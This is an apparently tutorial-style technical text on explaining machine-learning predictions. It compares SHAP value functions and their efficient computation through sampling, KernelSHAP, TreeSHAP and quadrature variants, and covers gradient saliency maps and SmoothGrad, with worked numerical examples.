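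Conditional scores are also harder to compute. Ten features form more than a thousand coalitions, and nearly all need their own conditional distribution. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) sorts the available methods into six classes. Some methods, like those of Aas and colleagues, generate values for the absent features, and others use regression to predict v(S) directly. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses networks pretrained on many tables, which can predict one column of a new table from the others.

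### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither rule is right in general. Marginal scores are true to the model because they credit only features it uses, while conditional scores are true to the data because they spread credit among features that carry the same information.

Their example of the first kind is a bank explaining to applicants why it refused them a loan. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they then replaced up to ten features with their averages, one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. The predicted risk fell much faster with marginal scores than with conditional ones. This result was almost guaranteed, because a linear model's marginal score is exactly the change from setting a feature to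 its average. But it still illustrates the practical point that changing an entry the model doesn't use cannot get anyone a loan.

Chen and colleagues illustrated the opposite case with gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, simulating a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores. A biologist looking for genes to test would rather see the whole correlated group than just the gene that a particular lasso happened to pick.

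This test isn't circular, because the 40 genes were fixed independently of either rule. But someone who wants to learn about the data, like the biologist, can often choose a more suitable model instead of a different value function. When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features, the marginal scores also reflected the correlations better.

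They also found the effect of the third copy in real data, using a model that predicted five-year mortality among 25,535 people in a US health survey from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, but adding it to the list of features to explain gave it a substantial conditional score and reduced the other features' scores. Conditional scores therefore depend on which features the analyst lists.

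I think the marginal rule is the better default, because most people use SHAP to learn what a particular model does with its inputs. But the outlier experiment is a serious reason for caution. When features are strongly correlated, marginal scores may mostly reflect how the model behaves on inputs it will never receive.

### Changing a feature in the world

The interventions that Janzing and colleagues describe affect only the program. If a real person takes up exercise, their weight and blood pressure may fall too, and a model that uses only blood pressure will respond. Causal Shapley values, also known as do-Shapley values, include these indirect effects:

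v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

Y is the outcome to explain, which may be a model's prediction or an event in the world. The do-operator now means setting the real features in S to the given values and letting everything that depends on them change accordingly.

To calculate this, we need a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The copied-feature example shows why the data alone are not enough:

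| Why x1 and x2 are always equal | v(x1 alone) | v(x2 alone) | Causal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2 | 1 | 1/2 | (1/2, 0) |
| x2 causes x1 | 1 | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) |
| something else causes both | 1 | 1/2 | (1/2, 0) |

All three explanations produce the same data. If x2 causes x1, changing x2 in the world changes the prediction, so x2 should get its attribution of 1/4 even though the model never uses it. Otherwise, its attribution should be 0.

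Even with a correct graph, the observed data may not determine the effect of changing a feature if an unmeasured factor influences both that feature and the outcome. Researchers call an effect identifiable if the graph and the data together determine it. Checking identifiability for every coalition could be very slow, but Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) proved in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that checking the effect of changing each feature on its own is enough.

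They also found a faster way to compute the scores exactly. Suppose x1 affects x2, x2 affects x3, and only x3 affects the outcome directly. Only the fixed feature closest to the outcome then matters, so the eight coalitions have only four distinct values. A chain of 20 features has 21 distinct values instead of more than a million. The algorithm finds the groups of coalitions that must have equal values and evaluates each group once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. When there are too many groups to evaluate in the available time, a companion method samples from different groups and can reduce the error by several orders of magnitude compared with earlier estimators.

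How much computation this avoids depends on the graph. If a predictive model uses all its features directly, each has its own arrow to the output and none can block another, so every coalition remains a separate group. The reduction is greatest when explaining outcomes in the world, or models that use few of the listed features. The results are exact only for the assumed causal model, which people often learn from data, starting from a hypothesised graph.

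### Choosing and reporting the background data

Marginal scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over the background data, so the choice of background determines whom a person is compared with. Suppose a linear model adds 2 points of risk for every missed payment, and an applicant has missed three. If the background is all applicants, who have missed one on average, missed payments score 2 · (3 − 1) = 4. If the background is rejected applicants, who have missed four on average, the score is 2 · (3 − 4) = −2. Both scores are correct, because this applicant has missed more payments than the average applicant but fewer than the average rejected one.

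Sundararajan and Najmi see this as a useful freedom. A rejected applicant can't become younger, so they suggest a baseline with the applicant's own age, which makes age score zero and leaves the credit to features that the applicant could change. (Integrated Gradients needs a baseline too, and raises similar questions.)

Values for the absent features can be drawn from the background data in two ways. For the model x1·x2 and the copied-feature data, taking both features from the same row gives an average output of 1/2. Drawing each from a different row gives 1/4, because both are then 1 only a quarter of the time. The total that SHAP divides between the features at (1, 1) therefore rises from 1/2 to 3/4, although both procedures use the same data and neither conditions on the present features.

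In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of the value function on five datasets, including real financial transactions. They computed all eight the same way, so differences in the scores came from the definitions rather than the software. The versions fell into families that ranked features similarly. A baseline of all zeros, which is easy to set up but may not match any record in the data, agreed poorly with the versions that drew on real data. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) warn that, for models that predict quantities such as temperature, off-manifold inputs and the choice of baseline can distort the size and direction of the reported effects.

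Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for studies to report them. Studies that use SHAP values should at least give the formula for the value function, because papers use the same name for different rules. Chen and colleagues use "interventional" for the marginal rule, but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for the causal one. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses "observational" for the path-dependent rule, and notes that the TreeSHAP software offers both that rule and the marginal one. Anyone using that software should state which they chose.

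The report should also include where the background rows came from, how many there were, and whether the values for absent features came from the same row. It should give the average output over those rows and the scale of the output, since a score of 0.25 means something different for a probability than for log-odds. For conditional scores, it should include the estimation method and the full list of features, including any that the model doesn't use. For causal scores, it should include the causal graph and the reasons for believing it.

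## Computing Shapley values: sampling, regression and decision trees

Given a value function, a formula determines the Shapley values, but calculating them can take a lot of arithmetic. The formula uses the value of every coalition, and each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. The small model has 8, a model with 15 features has 32,768, and a model with 30 has more than a billion. The marginal rule runs the model once per background row for each coalition, so with 100 rows, explaining one prediction of a 15-feature model takes about 3.3 million runs.

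Software can avoid this by estimating the scores from a sample of coalitions, which works for any model. For some kinds of model, such as decision trees, it can instead use the model's structure to compute exact scores without listing the coalitions.

### Which models allow exact scores

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that when the features are independent, computing a model's Shapley values is essentially as hard as computing its average output. One direction of the proof follows from completeness, because subtracting the sum of the Shapley values from the prediction gives the average output.

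For the other half, suppose we can compute the average output for any set of feature probabilities. We compute it several times, increasing the probability that each feature takes its value in the explained input. The increase is different each time. The results form a system of linear equations, and solving it gives the total value of the coalitions of each size. These totals are enough to compute the Shapley values, because Shapley's weights depend only on coalition size.

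The average output of a linear regression is easy to find because it equals the output at the average input. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Its average output depends on how often each possible sum occurs, and n yes-or-no features can produce 2^n different sums. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that computing exact Shapley values for these probabilities is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true. No known algorithm solves such a problem in polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the number of features), and finding one would prove that P = NP.

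*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extends this analysis to several value functions. In the table, "hard" means no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP.

| Model | Single baseline or marginal rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, a decision tree, or a sum of trees | Polynomial time | Polynomial time if features are independent, hard if the probabilities come from a dataset |
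| Many trees voting on a class | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Hard |

Shapley values are easy to compute for a sum of trees because they are additive: we can explain each tree separately and add up the Shapley values. Converting the total into a class label breaks this additivity, so a vote is hard to explain even if the trees are the same. This is a practical reason to explain an ensemble's raw score instead of its final decision.

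The conditional column also explains a limit of TreeSHAP, the standard algorithm for trees. TreeSHAP computes a path-dependent approximation of the conditional values, and Van den Broeck and colleagues concluded that it cannot be modified to compute the exact values in polynomial time.

These results concern the worst case as the number of features grows, so it is still possible to list all the coalitions of a 15-feature model. They also leave room for estimates, but *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) shows that even approximation is hard for some models. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, note that guaranteeing scores to within a fixed percentage is NP-hard in general. Such a guarantee would require distinguishing a tiny score from zero. Sampling methods offer weaker guarantees, such as an error that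 is small compared with the range of the model's outputs.

### Averaging over random orders

The Shapley value is an average over all the orders in which features can arrive, so we can estimate it from a random sample of orders. Permutation sampling works like this:

1. Shuffle the features into a random order.
2. Start with every feature absent and record the output.
3. Make the features present one at a time, in that order, and credit each with the change in output.
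4. Repeat with new random orders, and average each feature's credits.

In the small model, x1 gets a credit of 2 in every order, so a single order gives its exact value. The remaining 3 goes entirely to x2 or entirely to x3, with equal chance. After m orders, the estimates for x2 and x3 have a standard error of 1.5/√m, which is 0.15 for 100 orders and 0.015 for 10,000. Each extra decimal place therefore takes 100 times as many orders. With a single baseline, all of this error comes from interactions, because a feature that doesn't interact gets the same credit in every order.

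Completeness doesn't help detect the error. The credits add up to 5 in every order, so the estimates add up to 5 even after a single order, when they are either (2, 0, 3) or (2, 3, 0). A SHAP plot whose bars sum correctly may still show badly wrong values for individual features.

Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, prove an inequality for averages of independent random vectors that we can apply here. Let σ² be the expected sum of the squared errors, over all the features, after one order. Define the combined error as the square root of the sum of squared errors in the final estimates. Unless ε is very large, the probability that the combined error reaches ε is at most:

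2 · exp(−m·ε² / 4σ²)

For the small model, σ² is 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5. The inequality then guarantees, with 95% probability, a combined error below 0.3 after 738 orders. About 200 orders would be enough in practice, since the bound has to hold for every distribution with the same σ². (For three features it is of course easier to calculate all eight coalition values.)

Following each order with its reverse improves the estimate and adds little computation. If x2 comes before x3 in one order, it comes after x3 in the other, so each pair of orders gives both features exactly 1.5. This removes all the sampling error for any value function in which features interact only in pairs, but some error remains when three or more features interact.

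The early method of Shapley sampling values drew separate samples for each feature. Adding all the features one at a time in a single order takes less computation, because each intermediate coalition value is used in two contributions, that of the feature just added and that of the next one. An order of n features needs only n − 1 new coalition values, since the values of the empty and full coalitions are the same for every order.

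### KernelSHAP: the same scores from a regression

KernelSHAP uses every coalition value to estimate every feature's score. Lundberg and Lee started from LIME's linear fit, which weights the altered copies of the input by a rule of thumb, and worked out which weights would make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values.

The regression chooses φ0 and the scores to minimise a weighted sum of squared errors over all the coalitions S:

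sum of π(s) · [v(S) − φ0 − (sum of the scores of the features in S)]²

The weight π(s), called the Shapley kernel, depends only on the number s of features in the coalition. With C(n, s) for the number of coalitions of that size, it is:

π(s) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)]

For the empty and full coalitions the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite and the fit must match their values exactly. This fixes φ0 at the baseline output and makes the scores add up to the prediction minus that output. Software imposes these two constraints directly and leaves the infinite weights out of the regression.

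In the small model, φ0 is 0 and the scores must sum to 5. A one-feature coalition has weight 2/(3·1·2) = 1/3 and a two-feature coalition has weight 2/(3·2·1) = 1/3, so all six middle coalitions count equally. Because the scores sum to 5, we can write each squared error in terms of a single score. For example, φ1 + φ3 equals 5 − φ2.

| Coalition | Output | Squared error | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
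| x1 | 2 | (2 − φ1)² | (φ1 − 2)² |
| x2 and x3 | 3 | (3 − φ2 − φ3)² | (φ1 − 2)² |
| x2 | 0 | (0 − φ2)² | φ2² |
| x1 and x3 | 2 | (2 − φ1 − φ3)² | (φ2 − 3)² |
| x3 | 0 | (0 − φ3)² | φ3² |
| x1 and x2 | 2 | (2 − φ1 − φ2)² | (φ3 − 3)² |

The first two rows are smallest when φ1 is 2. Of the next two, one is smallest when φ2 is 0 and the other when φ2 is 3. They have equal weight, so the best choice is 1.5. The same is true of φ3 in the last two rows. The fit returns (2, 1.5, 1.5), which adds up to 5 as required.

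To see why the kernel works for any number of features, compare the scores of two features, i and j. In Shapley's formula, coalitions that contain both or neither cancel out of the difference φ(i) − φ(j). A coalition of size s that contains i but not j counts in favour of i twice, once because i has joined it and once because j has yet to join. Its two Shapley weights add up to:

(s − 1)!·(n − s)!/n! + s!·(n − s − 1)!/n! = n / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)]

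This is π(s) multiplied by n/(n − 1). Setting the derivatives to zero in the regression gives the same difference between the scores of i and j: the sum of π(s)·v(S) over the coalitions with i but not j, minus the sum over those with j but not i, all multiplied by n/(n − 1). The two methods therefore give the same differences between scores, and since the scores also have the same total, every score is the same.

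With many features, KernelSHAP runs the regression on a sample of coalitions. It draws them with probability proportional to the kernel, which gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, each one-feature coalition has 70 times the weight of a five-feature coalition.

The version in the SHAP software library samples without replacement to avoid evaluating the same coalition twice. It also pairs each coalition it draws with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. Fitting the small model only to the coalitions {x1} and {x2} would give (2, 0, 3), the same as a single random order. If we instead fit it to {x2}, {x3} and their complements, we get the exact answer from four of the six middle coalitions.

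### Choosing better samples

Musco and Witter describe sampling coalitions in proportion to their regression weight as a heuristic, and when they first submitted their paper, KernelSHAP had no strong accuracy guarantee for a finite sample. Their method, Leverage SHAP, samples coalitions by their leverage scores, a standard measure of how much a single data point can influence a regression. Calculating these scores normally means going through the whole table of up to 2^n coalitions, but Musco and Witter proved that in this regression the leverage score of a coalition of size s is 1/C(n, s). The algorithm can therefore pick a size from 1 to n − 1, with all sizes equally likely, and then pick a random coalition of that size. It adjusts the regression weights to account for this sampling.

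The number of coalition values needed is on the order of n·log(n/δ) + n/(ε·δ), which grows only slightly faster than the number of features, n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting scores then fit all the coalition values with a squared error at most 1 + ε times that of the true scores. This means that the total squared error in the scores themselves is at most ε·γ times the sum of the squared true scores, where γ is the ratio of what an additive explanation misses to what it captures. This ratio is zero for a model without interactions and grows as interactions become more important. The measured errors of regression-based methods also grew with γ.

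Musco and Witter tested the method on eight datasets, using tree models so they could get the correct scores from TreeSHAP. For four of the datasets, the table shows the average squared error relative to the sum of the squared true scores, with ten coalition values per feature.

| Dataset | Basic KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.0300 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
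| Adult | 0.0596 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
| NHANES | 0.0542 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 0.1180 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

The typical error on Communities (the square root of the squared error) fell from about 34% of the overall size of the scores to 15% and then 12%. Most of the improvement came from the library's refinements. Paired sampling alone cut the squared error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size.

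The trees in these tests were at most four levels deep, so no single tree could combine more than four features. A model with larger interactions would have a higher γ and probably larger errors. This is difficult to check for a big neural network because nobody can compute the correct scores for comparison.

Three papers from 2026 built on this work. Li, Yu and Low reduced the number of coalition values that theory requires when memory is limited. To keep the combined error below ε except with probability δ, their algorithm, Adalina, needs a number of the order of (n/ε²)·log(1/δ), and its memory use grows only in proportion to n. An earlier method with equally low memory use had a bound proportional to n/(ε²·δ). Cutting the chance of failure from 1% to 0.1% multiplies that older bound by ten and the new one by about 1.4. (These figures aren't directly comparable with Musco and Witter's,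 because ε is now an absolute error for coalition values within a fixed range.)

Adalina also reduces noise by learning what to subtract from the coalition values. Suppose a model's outputs all lie between 1,000 and 1,005. Subtracting 1,000 from every coalition value leaves the Shapley values unchanged but makes an estimator that multiplies raw values by random weights far less noisy. Adalina searches for the best adjustment of this kind during sampling. The same analysis explains why paired sampling did not help some estimators in earlier experiments. Paired sampling is certain to help estimators of this type when the product of a coalition's value and its complement's value is positive on average, as it is if every output is positive.

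Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, showed that many estimators that look different have the same kind of error. Each in effect uses a surrogate, a simpler function that approximates the coalition values. The Shapley values of a good surrogate are easy to compute, so sampling is needed only for the remainder:

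true scores = surrogate's scores + scores of (coalition values − surrogate)

The leading term of the mean squared error is the variance of the sampled correction divided by the number of samples, so a closer surrogate reduces the error at every sample size. In the small model, an additive surrogate with coefficients 2, 1.5 and 1.5 leaves remainders no larger than 1.5 for the six middle coalitions, whose original values go up to 3. EASE uses a first batch of coalitions to fit a surrogate and to decide which coalitions to sample next. It had lower errors than existing estimators for the same number of coalition values.

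Users also need to know how uncertain their estimates are. If two features score 0.30 and 0.28 with standard errors of 0.02, their ranking could easily be wrong, and cutting the standard errors to 0.002 would take about 100 times as many samples. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) provides standard deviations for a version of KernelSHAP that never draws the same coalition twice. The usual bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement to see how much the result varies, gives some uncertainty even after the program has evaluated every coalition and the scores are exact for the chosen value function. Aanes's bootstrap accounts for how many coalitions remain. In simple random sampling, for example, evaluating three quarters of a finite population halves the standard error given by the ordinary formula. In two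 simulations with life-expectancy data, Aanes's bootstrap did as well as or better than an existing one designed for finite populations.

### How TreeSHAP avoids the exponential sum

A decision tree sends each input down a path of yes-or-no splits to a leaf, and the leaf's value is the output. We can therefore calculate each leaf's contribution to the scores separately and add up the results. A feature that doesn't appear on the path to a leaf is a null player for that leaf. A tree six levels deep can use up to 63 features, but at most six of them matter for any one leaf.

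Each path also has a simple structure. Under the path-dependent rule, a leaf with value c adds this amount to v(S):

c · (product of o(j) for path features in S) · (product of w(j) for path features not in S)

Here o(j) is 1 if the explained input passes every split on feature j along the path and 0 otherwise, and w(j) is the share of training rows that pass those splits. Every coalition value is a product with one factor per feature, so we can add up many coalitions without listing them.

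In the tree that outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 otherwise, only one leaf has a nonzero value. If half of the training rows pass each split, then for a patient with both symptoms, each symptom has a factor of 1 when it is included in the feature subset and 1/2 when it is left out.

As TreeSHAP goes down the path, it keeps a list of totals, one for each possible number of present features. The list starts as [1]. After the fever split it is [1/2, 1], because the factor is 1/2 if fever is absent and 1 if present. After the cough split it becomes [1/4, 1, 1]. The middle entry adds the totals for fever alone (1/2) and cough alone (1/2). With more features, one entry can cover thousands of coalitions, but the list grows by only one entry per feature.

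At the leaf, the algorithm takes each feature back out of the list in turn. Removing cough gives [1/2, 1] again, which describes the coalitions that cough could join. With two features on the path, the Shapley weights for joining zero or one other feature are both 1/2, so the weighted total is 3/4. Making cough present changes its own factor from 1/2 to 1, and its score is:

80 · (1 − 1/2) · 3/4 = 30

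If a feature appears at several splits, TreeSHAP merges them into a single factor.

In a tree of depth D, the list has at most D + 1 entries. At each leaf, the algorithm removes up to D features from it, which takes about D steps per feature. Explaining one prediction with T trees of L leaves each therefore takes time proportional to T·L·D². For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, this product is 230,400, regardless of how many features the dataset has.

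In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) compared TreeSHAP with general-purpose sampling on a model of chronic kidney disease with 333 features and 10,745 patient visits. They estimated that sampling would take almost two days of processor time to produce reasonably precise scores for the whole dataset, and more than three years to produce interaction values. TreeSHAP also has no sampling error, so it gives the same scores every time for the same model and input.

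### Faster tree algorithms and rounding errors

Exact formulas can still give wrong answers on a computer because it rounds numbers to a limited precision. In 2022, Linear TreeSHAP reduced the D² factor in the running time to D. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, found that its numerical error could be up to 10^15 times that of their own method, TreeGrad-Shap. Linear TreeSHAP stores the list of totals as the values of a polynomial at several points, and recovering the results requires solving a system of equations that greatly magnifies rounding errors.

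TreeGrad-Shap avoids the list altogether. Suppose each of the other features on a path is present with probability t, independently of the rest. The average of the leaf's product is then a product of simple averages, one for each feature:

(1 − t)·w(j) + t·o(j)

If we also average over t from 0 to 1, every coalition gets exactly its Shapley weight. When we score cough, the only other feature is fever, whose factor is (1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2. Its average over t is 3/4, the same total as before.

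Gauss–Legendre quadrature finds such averages by evaluating the function at a few chosen values of t and adding the results with fixed weights. For a path with k different features, k/2 points (rounded up) give the exact answer. With two features one point is enough, and at t = 1/2 the factor for fever is indeed 3/4. All the factors lie between 0 and 1 before the leaf's value is included, so the calculation avoids subtracting large, nearly equal numbers, which can greatly magnify rounding errors.

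In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) use the same calculation for ordinary scores and extend it to interactions of any size. They found that eight points were enough to reach the limits of the computer's precision, even for very deep trees, so the computation per leaf barely depends on depth. On 12 models, their program was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.84. The largest gain was for a model that classifies images of clothing using 1,000 trees, up to 52 levels deep, where explaining 1,000 images took 0.78 seconds instead of 8.3.

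The speedups were larger for interactions between pairs of features, at 3.8 to 58 times on an ordinary processor. On a graphics processor, however, the new program computed interactions more slowly than the existing one for three of the 11 models that Wettenstein and colleagues could compare. They have merged their code for ordinary processors into XGBoost, a widely used library for tree models, where it replaces TreeSHAP.

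They also found that TreeSHAP became unstable on trees deeper than 32 levels, where its scores no longer added up to the right total. Completeness is a useful check here because TreeSHAP, unlike permutation sampling and KernelSHAP, doesn't force the scores to sum correctly.

*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) applies the integral to any model whose coalition values are products, or weighted sums of products, with one factor per feature. This includes Cox models, which are common in survival analysis and multiply a patient's risk by a factor for each feature. In one such problem with 396,065 features, exact scores required 198,033 points and took about five minutes to calculate on a graphics processor. Users can instead specify an acceptable error, and the program calculates in advance how many points will guarantee it. With an error of at most 10^−6 per score, the calculation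 took 0.36 seconds. The guarantee covers errors in approximating the integral, but not rounding errors.

For logistic regression, the difficulty of computing Shapley scores depends heavily on the output scale. On the log-odds scale the model is linear, and the scores follow directly from the coefficients. On the odds scale it is a product, so QuadraSHAP can compute the scores. On the probability scale, computing the exact scores is #P-hard when the features are independent.

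Unlike path-dependent values, marginal values require a comparison with every background row, which becomes slow for large datasets. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, speed this up by translating each leaf into a logical condition. In one example, the path to a leaf requires an age below 55, a sugar level of at least 75 and cholesterol below 210. The person whose prediction is being explained has age 35, sugar 60 and cholesterol 200, while the background row has age 60, sugar 80 and cholesterol 180. A mixture of the two reaches the leaf only if age comes from the person and sugar comes from the background row. Cholesterol can come from either because both values pass.

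The leaf is therefore worth 4 when age is present and sugar is absent, and 0 otherwise. If a condition needs p particular features present and q absent, and the leaf's value is c, the Shapley values are:

- c / [p · C(p + q, p)] for each feature that must be present
- −c / [q · C(p + q, q)] for each feature that must be absent

Age scores 4/2 = 2 and sugar scores −2. For yes-or-no inputs, the small model is already in this form, adding 2 when x1 is present and 3 when x2 and x3 are both present. The formula gives x1 a score of 2, and x2 and x3 scores of 1.5 each.

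Nadel and Wettenstein's program, WOODELF, records which splits each row passes as a string of zeros and ones, and processes many rows together. It explained 3 million predictions against 5 million background rows, with 127 features, in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor. The best existing method took 44 minutes. However, WOODELF's preparation step needs exponentially more computation as trees get deeper, and Wettenstein and colleagues consider the method impractical for very deep trees.

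### Errors that evaluating more coalitions does not remove

An exact algorithm for marginal values is exact only for the background rows it receives. The linear model that adds 2 points of risk per missed payment gave one applicant a score of 4 against the average of all applicants. Suppose the number of missed payments has a standard deviation of 2 among applicants, and the analyst uses a sample of 100 applicants as background. The sample average is typically off by about 0.2 payments, so the score is off by about 0.4 points. Using more background rows from the same population would reduce this error, but evaluating more coalitions wouldn't, because the calculation for a linear model already has no coalition error.

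More computation does not settle which value function to use. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives an example in which a model rejects a 35-year-old's loan application. The data include the applicant's age and a "life stage" (young, middle or older) that depends entirely on age. The marginal rule mixes values from different applicants, so it runs the model on a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". Under this rule, life stage scores +0.2299, more than any other feature. RelShap allows only combinations in which life stage matches age, so life stage scores exactly zero and age ranks first.

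Lee and colleagues computed both sets of scores exactly, using every coalition and every background row, so a KernelSHAP user who saw a score near 0.23 and drew more samples would only get closer to 0.2299. Lee and colleagues regard that score as an artifact of impossible inputs, but it shows that the program responds to the life-stage entry, which someone looking only at RelShap's zero could easily miss.

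## Gradient saliency maps and their variants

Computing a gradient saliency map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however many pixels the image has, whereas estimating SHAP scores can take thousands of runs of a model.

### From a class score to a heatmap

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. In such a model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly that pixel affects the score. A deep network is not linear, but very close to a given image it behaves almost like a linear model whose weights are the entries of the gradient. Drawing these weights as a map takes four steps:

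1. Run the image through the network and choose a class, usually the one with the highest raw score.
2. Work backwards from that score to the pixels, multiplying at each layer by how fast the layer's outputs change with its inputs. This procedure, called backpropagation, ends with one number for each colour channel of each pixel.
3. For each pixel, take the largest absolute value among its red, green and blue channels.
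4. Draw these values as brightness.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 channel values, and a single backward pass gives the gradient for all of them. Estimating the gradient by nudging each value in turn would take 150,528 extra runs of the model.

The third step discards information. If the gradient at a pixel is 0.2 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.1 for blue, the pixel's brightness in the map is 0.7. The map doesn't show which colour that value came from, or that adding green would lower the score.

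Simonyan and colleagues also knew that a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object. So when they drew boxes around objects, they used the map's brightest 5% of pixels to learn the object's colours and its dimmest 30% to learn the background's, and a colour-segmentation program then found the outline. Their 46.4% error in the public competition therefore depends on both the segmentation program and the maps.

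### Sensitivity and contribution

The score is sensitive to changes in a bright pixel, but that pixel may have contributed nothing to the score. For example, the model 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3 has an output of 2 and a gradient of (2, 3, 0) at the input (1, 0, 1). The gradient is largest for x2, but x2 is at its baseline value of 0, so all of the output comes from x1.

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) describes a similar case with a photograph of a camera. Most of the pixels with high gradients lay outside the camera. Those pixels might have provided useful context, so the researchers blacked out parts of the image to the left of and above the camera. In the new image, most of the high-gradient pixels still lay outside the camera. A blacked-out area contains no evidence about the object, but the score can still be sensitive to what might appear there.

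Multiplying each gradient entry by the feature's value is a common way to turn sensitivities into contributions. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient × input as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The approximation is exact for a linear model, where a feature with weight 4 and value 0.5 contributes 2.

For the small model at (1, 1, 1), every feature equals 1, so gradient × input equals the gradient, (2, 3, 3), and its scores also sum to 8 instead of 5. The method counts the joint effect of x2 and x3 twice. In general, it counts a product of k features k times.

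Multiplying by the input removes the gradient's dependence on units. If we measure x2 in units half as large and x3 in units twice as large, the same input becomes (1, 2, 0.5). The gradient changes to (2, 1.5, 6), which makes x3 look four times as important as x2, but gradient × input is still (2, 3, 3).

Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that for sufficiently smooth models, any attribution method that meets completeness and two other common requirements equals gradient × input, with the input measured from the baseline, plus a remainder. The remainder is zero for linear models. For the small model's Shapley values, (2, 1.5, 1.5), the remainder is (0, −1.5, −1.5).

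*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that multiplying the gradient by the pixel values always gives black pixels a score of zero if the software encodes black as 0. The map for a black ball on a white background can therefore never highlight the ball. The product also looks sharper than the gradient alone, but some of that sharpness may come from edges in the photograph.

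### Saturation

Neural networks often use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example of how this can hide a contribution:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

| x | ReLU(1 − x) | f(x) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and x is the only feature, so it must be responsible for the whole increase. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero, a problem called saturation. Gradient × input is also zero, as *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes, because it multiplies 2 by 0.

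*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) extends the example to two features with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). At (1, 1), both gradients are zero, and setting either feature alone to 0 leaves the output unchanged, as with "1 OR 1". Each feature's Shapley value is 1/2.

The zero gradient correctly describes the effect of a slight change, so saturation is a problem only for people who want to know what produced the output. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) accounts for the rest of the output by also giving scores to the network's biases, the constants that its neurons add. At x = 2, this method assigns the whole output to the constant 1, so the scores add up to the output but x still gets a score of zero. Integrated Gradients handles saturation by adding up gradients at points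 between the baseline and the input.

Gradient × input can also give an input too large a score. Shrikumar and colleagues consider ReLU(x − 10), which starts to rise when x passes 10. At x = 9.99, the method assigns x a score of 0. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the method assigns 10.01 to x and −10 to the bias.

### Noisy maps and SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps usually look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the object and the background. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this happens because the gradient fluctuates sharply with very small changes to the image. To illustrate this, they gradually changed an image into another that looked identical to the human eye, and recorded the gradient at a single pixel along the way. The network classified every image correctly, but the pixel's gradient changed considerably.

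A function's gradient can vary widely even when its output looks smooth. For example, x + 0.001·sin(1000·x) stays within 0.001 of x, but its gradient swings between 0 and 2. ReLU networks have a similar problem because they are piecewise linear, and the gradient jumps where the input crosses from one linear piece to another.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · sum over n copies of [gradient at (x + random noise)]

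The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero. Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps when the noise's standard deviation was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change from using more than 50 copies. For the rippling function, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 covers several ripples, and the average of 50 gradients is typically within about 0.1 of the underlying trend's slope, which is 1.

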